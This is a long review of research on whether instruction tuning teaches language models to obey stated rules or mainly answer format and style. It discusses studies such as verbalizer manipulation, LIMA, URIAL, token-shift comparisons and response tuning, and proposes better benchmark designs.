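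However, the prompts never stated that "cat" meant entailment, so the models had to infer the code from examples, which is a different skill from following a stated one. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, stated the code in the prompt and gave no examples. A model might have to answer "foo" for a positive film review and "bar" for a negative one. Across nine datasets, models of up to 30 billion parameters did worse with meaningless labels than with ordinary ones, but the gap almost disappeared for the strongest OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4. A model cannot get "foo" right by recognizing a familiar layout, so GPT-4 must have used the instruction.

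Li and colleagues also swapped the ordinary labels, so that the correct answer for a positive review was "negative". Flan-T5 then scored well below 50%, so it usually gave the ordinary label despite the instruction. GPT-4 averaged 15.7 points below its score with ordinary labels, and was close to chance with the hardest swaps. A model could fail this test even if it had read the instruction, because the instruction conflicts with a habit. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts the same test to models that also take images.

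### Tuning on stripped or false instructions

Webson and Pavlick changed the prompts given to finished models, whereas Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions in the tuning data. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. When a task had a fixed set of answers, they reduced its definition to a list of those answers. In one task, for example, the model is given a short story with two possible middles and must answer 1 or 2 to show which makes the story incoherent. They shortened that definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with open-ended answers, such as writing a question about a paragraph, they deleted the definition.

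Models tuned and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well on held-out tasks as models tuned and tested with full ones. This held for classification and open-ended tasks, and for 10 to 800 training examples per task. Kung and Peng also retrained the 3-billion-parameter T0 on stripped versions of its own prompts, and its overall score fell only from 61.9 to 60.7.

Another experiment kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each tuning prompt with one whose answer had the right form but was wrong. With up to 50 training examples per task, the resulting models did almost as well as those tuned with correct worked examples. With 200, the models tuned with correct worked examples pulled slightly ahead.

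Kung and Peng then compared tuned models with random guessing among the permitted answers. On classification tasks, the untuned T5 gave a permitted answer only 27% of the time and the correct one 12.8% of the time. Tuning on a single example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Random guessing scored 42.6%, so nearly all of this apparent improvement could have come from learning to give a permitted answer. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, about nine points above guessing, so further tuning taught it something beyond the format.

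The prompts with stripped definitions also contained two worked examples, which greatly limits what the finding shows. People can often work out a task from two solved items and a list of permitted answers, without a description. The models did use such examples. When Kung and Peng put false ones in the test prompts, scores fell for every model, especially on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". Their results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who found a clear benefit from tuning on full definitions when the definition was the model's only guide to the task. Kung and Peng attribute that benefit, and the similar drop when FLAN's developers removed its instructions, to the information that instructions give about permitted answers, but their own experiments don't establish this for prompts without worked examples.

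Much of the text in these definitions may also be redundant for any reader. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) sorts the definitions' content into eight types, such as descriptions of the input, the action and the output. According to Kung and Peng's summary of its results, a model can do as well or better when the definition keeps only the description of what the user wants. Ignoring the rest is therefore not necessarily a sign that a model has failed to read the definition.

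A model's handling of the answer format can make its score understate its ability as well as overstate it. Kung and Peng found that T0 scored poorly on Super-NaturalInstructions partly because only 65% of its classification answers were among those permitted. This left its accuracy at 34%, below random guessing. When they restricted its output to the permitted answers, accuracy rose to 51%, above both random guessing and a small Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction (47%). T0 had apparently understood these tasks better than its original score suggested.

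The clearest sign that a model used the definitions came from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions with machine-written responses. Without tuning on the benchmark, Alpaca scored 44.4 on open-ended tasks with full definitions and 34.8 with the definitions removed. Its accuracy on classification tasks fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%, but the stripped version of those tasks still listed the labels. A LLaMA model tuned on the benchmark itself lost only about three points on each kind of task when the definitions were stripped throughout.

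The training data may explain the contrast. In the benchmark, thousands of inputs share one definition and usually make the task obvious, so a model gains little from using the definition. In Alpaca's data, the instruction changes from one example to the next and is often the only clue to what the response should be. Part of Alpaca's drop may be due to the unfamiliar prompt, since Alpaca wasn't trained on prompts with missing definitions. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters and none trained with reinforcement learning, and they left open how well base models already understand instructions.

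### Mentioning letters and writing with them

A model could also produce unusual output simply because the prompt contains unusual text. Words in a prompt tend to recur in the response whatever their role, so a model that writes "Danube" after reading a rule about rivers may partly be echoing the topic. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* describes an experiment designed to separate echoing from obedience. The researchers compiled more than 60 letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD, and gave five models three kinds of prompt:

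- The first asked for a short story in ordinary English.
- The second explained that someone could build the words of a new language from the listed pairs, then asked for a story in English.
- The third described the same language and asked for a story written in it.

The list is the same in the second and third prompts. A model that echoed its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally often after both, while a model that followed the request would use them only after the third. None of the prompts included a sample of the language. Each model wrote 50 stories for each kind of prompt, and the researchers calculated the percentage of adjacent letter pairs in each story that came from the list. These are the medians for the complete outputs.

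| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs mentioned, story in English | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.03 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

The low figure for Qwen3 with reasoning is misleading because its full output includes long passages of reasoning in English. In its stories alone, 62.9% of pairs came from the list after the third prompt and 2.1% after the second. All five models showed some echoing, using the pairs more often after the second prompt than after the first. But for the four tuned models, this echoing was far too weak to explain what they wrote in the invented language.

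Llama, the only base model, had the weakest result. It used the rare pairs slightly more in the invented language than in ordinary stories, but the difference between the second and third prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.23), so its behaviour is consistent with echoing. The contrast with the other models fits the idea that tuning makes models act on requests, but Llama's pretraining also differed from theirs, and the experiment included no tuned version of Llama.

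A model could pass this test by reading little more than the list of letters and the last sentence of the prompt, because the second prompt ends by asking for a story "in English" and the third by asking for one "in this language". A meaningless string of letters from the list would also pass.

The results of another task in the same study are harder to explain as a reaction to format. The researchers asked for English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". A second version of the prompt added that the extra verb should feel random in its context. Both versions call for the same format, so a model that reacted only to format would respond to them in the same way. All five models, including Llama, used verbs that were less similar in meaning to the neighbouring words under the second version. They also marked fewer verbs correctly, which suggests that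 the added requirement made the task harder.

Most of the models failed at the hardest task, a translation into digits and punctuation. The prompt spells out every number (it defines "eight" as "cat" and "zero" as the space between words), so a model cannot produce the answer by copying from it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. These failures don't show whether a model misread the rules or read them correctly but could not combine all 17.

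### Newer models and older benchmarks

The early results no longer support a general claim that language models are unaffected by what an instruction means. T0++ was already a partial exception in 2021, and GPT-4 handled the meaningless labels. The 2024 and 2025 models in the letter-pair experiment are also well behind current ones. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), learners built on models such as GPT-5.2 had to discover a hidden rule after an instruction that misleadingly pointed to colour matching. They consistently proposed colour matching on the first trial, then changed to the correct rule as evidence came in. The instruction determined their first guess, whereas T0++ had mostly kept doing the inference task when the prompt asked about grammar. A learner built on DeepSeek V3.2 did not find the rule even with complete information.

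The criticism of benchmarks has held up better. If the input already reveals the task, accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model used the instruction, however capable the model is. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave tuned open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with an instruction to reply with only the label of the correct option. When the options had ordinary numbers, the format already made the task clear, and removing the instruction lowered average accuracy by just 1.9 points.

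With Roman numerals as labels, models lost an average of 10.8 points when the instruction was removed, but some lost far more. Three Qwen models and the larger OLMo 2 scored between 68% and 79% with the instruction, and lost between 26 and 42 points without it. With ordinary numbers, the same four models lost less than 2 points, so the instruction evidently affected how they wrote the answer much more than whether they found the right one. Several other models scored under 3% with Roman numerals even when given the instruction, so their scores could barely fall, which kept the average loss down.

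Lim and Lim interpret such low scores as a failure to follow simple instructions, and many models did answer with an ordinary digit when told to use a letter or a Roman numeral. But the scoring counted only exact matches, so "II. Kidney" would have earned nothing. They also ran a test in which they deleted the text of the options and left only the labels, expecting a model that followed the instruction to score 25% by chance. The average was 23.3% with ordinary numbers and 13.0% with Roman numerals. A model that pointed out that the options were blank would have scored zero, although that is arguably the most useful answer.

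A benchmark for instruction following therefore needs a baseline that guesses at random among the permitted answers, and separate scores for the form of an answer and its correctness. It also needs pairs of prompts that share an input and a format but require different responses. The river rule easily meets this last requirement, since the same question about bread should get visibly different answers with and without the rule.

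Evidence that a model reads instructions does not show at which stage of training it learned to. Lim and Lim compared five tuned models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, tuning raised accuracy by 1 point when the answer was requested as an ordinary number, 14 points as a letter and 30 as a Roman numeral. Its knowledge of the subjects had hardly changed, and the gain came from giving the answer in the requested form. Llama 8B instead gained most with ordinary numbers. Even with three worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen base model trailed the tuned one by 17 points with Roman numerals and 27 with letters.

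## The superficial alignment hypothesis: LIMA and prompted base models

If tuning mainly teaches a model to give its answers in the requested form, a small amount of it should be enough, and a good prompt might even replace it. Zhou and colleagues tested the first idea with LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on only 1,000 examples. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested the second by giving base models a fixed prompt with three worked examples. Both teams concluded that their results strongly supported the superficial alignment hypothesis. But most of their test questions were ordinary ones that a model can answer well without obeying an unusual rule.

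### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted a wide variety of prompts, with responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from a Reddit forum and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

To keep the style uniform, LIMA included Stack Exchange answers only if they were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and not written in the first person. It also changed "This article" to "The following answer" in the wikiHow articles. Most of the prompts it describes, such as "How to cook an omelette?", give a topic but don't restrict the form of the answer.

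The researchers chose the final model by hand, from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data, after reading its answers to 50 development prompts. They could not rely on the usual measure, how well the model predicts held-out answers, because it got worse during training while the model's own responses improved.

### How people rated its answers

A second group of researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and Reddit users wrote the other 70. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another model's and chose the better one, or answered that neither was significantly better. *MetaAI*, a critique of the paper on the forum LessWrong, lists how often each model won. The remaining comparisons were ties.

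| LIMA compared with | LIMA better (%) | Neither (%) | Other model better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| Bard (Google) | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18 | 25 | 57 |

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned that model from the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples. LIMA won twice as often as it lost, with about a fiftieth of the data. It also came out slightly ahead of DaVinci003, even though that model had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

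The paper's summary adds LIMA's ties to its wins, which gives 43% against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. The LessWrong critique objects to this way of counting and estimates that raters forced to pick a winner would have chosen GPT-4 71% of the time. It also faults Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks and for giving their 30 safety prompts only to LIMA. LIMA responded safely to 80% of those prompts, but without results for other models it is hard to tell whether that is good.

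Some readers thought the critique went too far. One replied that human judgement is generally better than most benchmarks, which can contain badly designed or leaked questions, and that GPT-4 was a very hard model to compete with. Another pointed out that benchmarks like MMLU measure ability, which this kind of tuning was unlikely to improve. That seems fair, since according to the hypothesis, abilities come from pretraining.

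Other researchers did run benchmarks, and the results for LIMA's data depended on which ones they used. *LIMIT* (2023) reports that models tuned on it did worse on traditional language benchmarks than models tuned on a few thousand random examples from another instruction dataset, but that GPT-4 preferred their open-ended writing. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), found that tuning on LIMA's data raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 53.1% to 55.9% on a set of factual benchmarks. But they also found that models tuned on the 1,000 longest responses in an ordinary dataset could beat models tuned on LIMA's hand-picked ones when GPT-4 and PaLM-2 were the judges. This could be because long responses are especially good training data or because the judges favor longer answers.

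A more serious problem is that raters may prefer a wrong answer in a pleasant style, and they may also overlook a failure to follow a rule. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of a set of test problems and the mathematics-tuned model solved 46.5%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the answers, using the LIMA paper's wording, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned one 0.24% of the time. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model. Crowd workers might have caught more errors, but Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

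### Prompts unlike the training data

Zhou and colleagues also read LIMA's answers to 50 random test prompts. They rated half of the answers excellent, and all but six met the prompt's requirements.

Forty-three of those prompts had a training example in a somewhat similar format, such as a letter or a request for advice, so the researchers added 13 prompts to the other seven to make a set of 20 that they called out-of-distribution. Of LIMA's responses to this set, 20% failed, 35% passed and 45% were excellent, which is close to its results on the other prompts. The set included a request for a stand-up routine about a Californian power company in the style of George Carlin and a request to order a pizza. LIMA responded to the pizza request with instructions for ordering online and a note that it could not place the order itself.

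With only 20 prompts, four failures are compatible with a true failure rate from about 6% to 44%. The prompts also cover only new types of task, like those held out from FLAN's and T0's training, and are much less strange than the river rule.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, the researchers tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade how helpful the models' responses were on a scale from 1 to 6.

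- **Diversity:** 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange worked significantly better than 2,000 wikiHow prompts, all of which ask how to do something.
- **Quality:** Stack Exchange answers chosen without the filters for quality and style produced a model that scored half a point lower.
- **Quantity:** Increasing the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold made no measurable difference.

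Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than variety. The grading instructions are another weakness, because they describe a top-scoring response as one that uses headings, bullet points or numbered lists. If a model learns that style from its first 2,000 examples, its grade may stop rising even if it keeps improving at doing what prompts require. The plateau is therefore good evidence that models need few examples to learn style, but weak evidence about how many they need to learn to follow rules.

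### Six examples with a specified structure

The paper's most direct result on in-context rules is in an appendix. In preliminary experiments, LIMA answered many questions well but could not reliably follow prompts that specified the answer's structure, such as a summary in bullet points or an article with several named elements. The researchers added six training examples with format constraints. One type asked for a product page with the sections "Highlights", "About the Product" and "How to Use", and another asked for questions and answers based on an article. They then tried a few prompts with format constraints and found that the responses were much better.

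The appendix shows the outputs for two prompts. One asks for a marketing plan for a coffee shop with five named elements, such as a definition of the target audience and a timeline with a budget. Without the six examples, LIMA wrote an executive summary and a list of what the plan supposedly contained. With them, it wrote a section for each element under the requested headings, although its training data contained no marketing plans. The other prompt asks for a news report about employment as bullet points. Without the six examples, LIMA appears to have continued the report with more paragraphs and a quotation from a politician, much as a base model might. With them, it gave a short bulleted summary.

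Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, six examples cannot have taught LLaMA what a marketing plan contains or how headings work. Zhou and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the model already had these abilities and needed only a hint to use them.

However, LIMA had already learned the style of a helpful assistant from the rest of its data, where many responses contained lists and headings. If tuning only selected a format, that data should have been enough. LIMA still lacked a connection between the structure named in the prompt and the structure of its response. Six examples of that connection were apparently enough for LIMA to extend it to headings that no example had used, as the disposition view would predict.

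The failure before those examples is also hard to explain on the disposition view. Training on nearly a thousand varied requests, each paired with a response that fulfilled it, should have taught a general tendency to treat prompts as binding. Instead, LIMA seems to have learned to follow a request's topic but not its instructions about structure. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that practice with one kind of task specification mostly failed to help with another. Perhaps the tendency is general only within a broad kind of rule, and a model needs a little practice with each kind.

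The new structures were also fairly close to the ones used in training. A model that had learned to turn the names listed in a prompt into headings and write something under each could produce both the product page and the marketing plan. It would be applying a known constraint to new values, and this method would not help it follow the river rule.

These findings come from a handful of outputs that the researchers inspected. They report no failure rate before or after adding the six examples, and they did not test six examples of another kind for comparison. LIMA's responses also varied between samples, and the researchers warn that an unlucky sample can be weak. A footnote describes the experiment as removing examples from the dataset, which suggests that the final LIMA was trained on the six. If so, the model that raters compared with GPT-4 had been trained to follow stated structures.

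### Thirty conversations

LIMA could hold a conversation to some extent and refer back to earlier messages, even though none of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange. But in 6 of 10 test conversations, it failed to follow a request within three exchanges.

The researchers then tuned a new version with 30 additional dialogues. They wrote 10 themselves and adapted the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In one test conversation, a user asks what the model would do with a time machine, then asks it to rewrite the answer as a fictional essay. The original LIMA mostly repeated its answer, while the new version wrote a story about meeting an adviser to the pharaoh.

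The test covered only ten conversations, but the drop in failures is too large to dismiss. Thirty dialogues could hardly have taught the model to write stories, so they must have brought out an ability it already had. They also trained the model to treat a later message as a request about an earlier one, so the disposition view can explain the improvement too. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model still followed a rule from the first message several messages later.

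### Comparing tokens before and after tuning

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of what tuning changes. Their method has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The researchers record where the tuned model's actual choice ranks in the base model's list.

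They call a position unshifted if the base model also ranks the tuned model's top token first, marginal if it ranks that token second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower. They applied this to 1,000 prompts, mostly ordinary requests plus some harmful ones. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and the chat model's top token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models had similarly low shares of shifted positions.

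In one example, the user asks who created Superman. The chat model's answer begins "Thank you for asking!" and then names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". The two models' most probable next tokens just before "artists" were as follows.

| Rank | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | writers (58.2%) | artists (48.4%) |
| 2 | cre, the start of "creators" (16.4%) | writers (45.4%) |
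| 3 | artists (13.2%) | cre (3.3%) |

The chat model's choice, "artists", is third on the base model's list, so the position is marginal. Either word would have given a correct answer. In another example, the answer is "Chihuahua", which the base model ranked first when given the beginning of the chat model's response.

The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry", and were more common near the start of a response. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports a related pattern for LoRA, which tunes a small set of added parameters. The changes were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, so tuning may mostly affect how sentences begin.

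*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same measure to reasoning and mathematics and finds the same pattern. After ordinary fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. A form of reinforcement learning changed even less.

### Why a few tokens can matter

The two models could write very different answers even if few tokens are shifted, because the base model in this test always continues the tuned model's text rather than its own. For Llama 2, the base model's top-ranked token differed from the tuned model's at 22.3% of positions. If these differences were spread evenly and independently, a base model writing on its own would diverge from the tuned model's answer after about four tokens on average. The differences are more common early in the answer, so it would probably diverge sooner. One different token at the start can determine whether the model goes on to write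 an answer or another question.

The earlier answer about why bread rises, which followed the river rule by ending its two sentences in "Danube" and "Orinoco", has 24 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The river names make up 8% of them. A base model could rank each of the other 22 tokens first and still never produce a river name by itself. The share of shifted tokens would then be about the same as for Llama 2 on ordinary questions, even though only the tuned model obeyed the rule.

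The measure could even miss one of those two shifts. After a sentence that ends in "Danube", a base model may well rank another river highly, because base models are best at continuing patterns. The first river would then be the only shifted token, even though the whole answer depended on it.

A small change with wide effects fits both views of tuning, so we cannot use the share of shifted tokens to decide between them. A more informative test would compare the base and tuned models at the places where a rule requires an unusual token, with and without the rule in the prompt. Neither Lin and colleagues nor *The Imitation Game* reports shifts separately for prompts with such rules.

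### URIAL: an assistant made with a prompt

If tuning changes so few tokens, a prompt might be able to produce the same changes. Lin and colleagues' method for this, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every question. The prompt first describes a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, then gives general rules, such as being helpful and honest, structuring answers well and avoiding harmful content. It ends with three example questions and their answers. The first question is how to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer is a polite refusal. The other two are about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights and about types of renewable energy. Their answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list and end by inviting further questions. The user's question comes next in the list, and the base model continues the document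 with an answer.

GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety. These are the averages.

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 when given a few examples with plain, short answers. Human raters who compared 100 pairs of answers preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and the tuned Mistral in 8.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. Lin and colleagues still thought tuning might be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

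One of their sample conversations suggests that the model was partly imitating the examples. A user asked Llama 2 7B for a Bloody Mary recipe, then for variations and names. The model began three of its four replies with "Hello!" and gave a numbered list in each of those three. The other reply was a brief response to the user's thanks, so the model did not copy the format regardless of context.

### Retesting URIAL

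Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. For all nine base models, the official tuned version had a higher average score over the two turns than the base model with URIAL. The results for four of the nine are below.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
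|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions on the first turn only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. With Llama 3 and GPT-4, the tuned versions scored much higher, especially on the second turn. Their developers had given them much more than light instruction tuning, so the gap shows the value of post-training as a whole.

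Part of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings. When the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 always picked the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 7.00 on the first turn with URIAL and 6.61 with no examples. With more random sampling, the base model did much worse, while the tuned model hardly changed. This fits the idea that the base model already tends to answer ordinary questions decently and that tuning makes it do so more reliably.

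Zhao and colleagues also tested every combination of URIAL's three examples on Mistral 7B v0.2, with and without the written rules. More examples raised MT-Bench scores on the first turn, but the rules had no noticeable effect on either turn. This is weak evidence that base models copy demonstrations and ignore stated rules, because the rules were so general that a good answer would usually satisfy them, and MT-Bench did not score whether the model followed them. A rule that no example follows, such as the river rule, would have been a much better test.

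The examples may not have taught the base model much about the link between a question and its answer either. When the researchers deleted the three questions and kept only the answers, Mistral's first-turn score was 6.94, compared with 6.99 when they kept both. The score fell to 5.90 when they deleted the answers instead, and to 4.13 when they used answers from unrelated kinds of question. So the model seems to have learned mainly the style of an answer from URIAL's examples. The questions mattered more when there were six examples, and including them raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.98 to 7.81.

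The most useful comparison is between putting examples in a base model's prompt and tuning the model on the same examples. For Mistral, the two methods worked about equally well on the first turn with up to 50 examples, but only tuning kept improving with more. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompted result. A few good examples can therefore work as well in a prompt as in training, at least for single questions.

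On the second turn, however, adding more of the examples, which all had a single exchange, to the prompt made the models worse at answering a follow-up, eventually worse than with no examples. Tuning on more of them made the models better. Tuning seems to have taught the models something beyond the pattern in the examples, which is closer to what the disposition view predicts. But the prompted models may simply have copied the single-exchange layout too closely. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's examples to two exchanges each, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

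### Tests with checkable constraints

Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that earlier studies of whether tuning is superficial relied on human raters or language models to judge responses. They instead used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A pleasant style does not improve the score of a response that breaks the constraint.

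Using less data does not seem to be better for IFEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares several methods of selecting a small, high-quality subset of a dataset. The selected data improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models tuned on the full dataset did better on IFEval. The paper's explanation is that following instructions depends more on how much the data covers. A larger dataset probably also contains more examples with constraints, and LIMA's six examples suggest that discarding even a few of these could lower scores substantially. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise found that IFEval scores kept rising with more tuning examples, though less predictably than scores in mathematics or coding.

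Tuning on instruction data does not guarantee better instruction following either. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) describes a model tuned on instructions with LoRA that did no better overall than the model it started from on IFEval, which tests rules that a program can check. The tuned model did worse on some types of constraint, including those on which language to use, but there were few prompts of each type, and the paper treats these differences as descriptive only.

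## Instruction following from training that omits instructions or covers one task

Models can also become much better at following instructions when their tuning data contains no instructions, or only one kind. Hewitt and colleagues tuned base models on responses alone and, in separate experiments, on single tasks such as writing poems. They also adjusted an untuned base model's output with three hand-written rules. Ordinary instruction tuning worked better than any of these methods, but most of them turned a base model that rarely gave a usable answer into one that often did.

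### Tuning on responses alone

Response tuning trains a model on instruction-tuning data with the instructions deleted. Hewitt and colleagues took the 1,030 examples in LIMA's dataset, replaced each instruction with an empty string and kept the chat template. The loss is the same as in instruction tuning, except that it uses p(response | empty string) instead of p(response | instruction).

One LIMA example pairs a question about the drawbacks of planting trees for carbon offsets with a list of common concerns. In response tuning, the model sees only the list. It can learn what good responses look like in general, but it never sees which response belongs to which request. After training, the user's instruction goes into the slot that was empty throughout training.

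The researchers tuned two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and a February 2024 version of OLMo. They measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two responses to the same instruction is better. Their version of the score corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses. They compared each tuned model with the same base model tuned on LIMA's full instruction-response pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean that deleting the instructions made no difference. The figures are averages over five training runs.

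| Base model | Win rate without tuning | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

The response-tuned models won about three comparisons for every four they lost. The untuned models almost never won.

Hewitt and colleagues tested two simple explanations. The first was that the chat template's labels, "user" and "assistant", might have been enough to indicate that one speaker answers the other. When the researchers used "A" and "B" instead, Llama's win rate fell only to 41.8%. The second was that some responses restate the question before answering it, and the model could have learned from these how answers relate to requests. The researchers used GPT-4 to find 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrite them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate was then 43.3%, almost the same as before, although it varied much more between training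 runs.

### Whether base models already match responses to instructions

If response tuning doesn't teach a model which response belongs to which instruction, the base model must already have some of that information. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with what they call the response-ranking capability. They took two unrelated pairs from the Alpaca dataset and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(another instruction's response | instruction)

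A model that ignored the instruction would pass about half the time. The base Llama 2 passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, tuning did not improve the models' ability to match responses to instructions. Some of the failures are probably due to response length. Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so a model can fail simply because the right response is much longer than the wrong one.

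A model can pass this test and still not follow instructions, because both responses may be very improbable. Suppose a prompt states the river rule and asks why bread rises. The table gives made-up probabilities for four continuations, and many other texts share the remaining probability. The last column is a crude approximation of response tuning that multiplies the probability of anything that reads like an assistant's response by 1,000, without rescaling the probabilities to add up to one.

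| Continuation | Base model | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Another rule, about mountains | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| An ordinary explanation of bread | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| An explanation with a river at the end of each sentence | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| A recipe for tiramisu | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 |

The base model passes the ranking test because it gives the explanation with rivers 100 times the probability of the tiramisu recipe. But it doesn't follow the instruction, because it is far more likely to continue the prompt with another rule than with either of these. After the increase, the most probable of the four continuations is an explanation of bread, so the model now answers the question.

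It still leaves out the rivers, because this imaginary base model gives the ordinary explanation a higher probability than the one that obeys the rule, and multiplying the probability of every response by the same number cannot change their order. The ranking test would miss this because it compares the right response with a response to an unrelated request, and matching the topic is usually enough to pass. A stricter test would compare two answers to the same question, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it.

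### A second study, with requirements counted one by one

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning independently at about the same time. They tuned four newer base models on the responses from three datasets: Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly (15,000 examples written by people). Human raters judged answers to 805 instructions and found 5% of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's answers acceptable, compared with 97% after tuning on Alpaca's responses alone and 99% after tuning on its full instruction-response pairs. The gap was wider with Dolly, at 87% for responses alone and 96% for full pairs.

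They also used InFoBench, which comes closer than AlpacaEval to measuring whether a model follows rules. It splits each of 500 instructions into separate requirements and measures the percentage that the model's responses meet. These are the percentages for models tuned on Alpaca.

| Base model | Untuned | Response tuning | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 69 | 77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 74 | 79 |
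| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 34 | 71 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 60 | 68 |

Response tuning accounts for between 80% and 90% of the improvement that instruction tuning brings. But any sensible answer would meet many of the requirements in the prompts. One prompt asks for five open-ended questions about thermodynamics for a high school physics exam, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, separated by a semicolon. Any reasonable set of questions on the topic would meet several of these requirements. The response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions with keywords, but it put the keywords before each question and separated them with commas. The instruction-tuned Llama put them after each question and used semicolons.

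That was the arbitrary part of the prompt and the most like the river rule. An and colleagues conclude that training on pairs makes a model more sensitive to what a prompt requires. They don't report separate results for arbitrary requirements, so training on pairs could help with such rules by much more than the average gap of 4 to 8 points.

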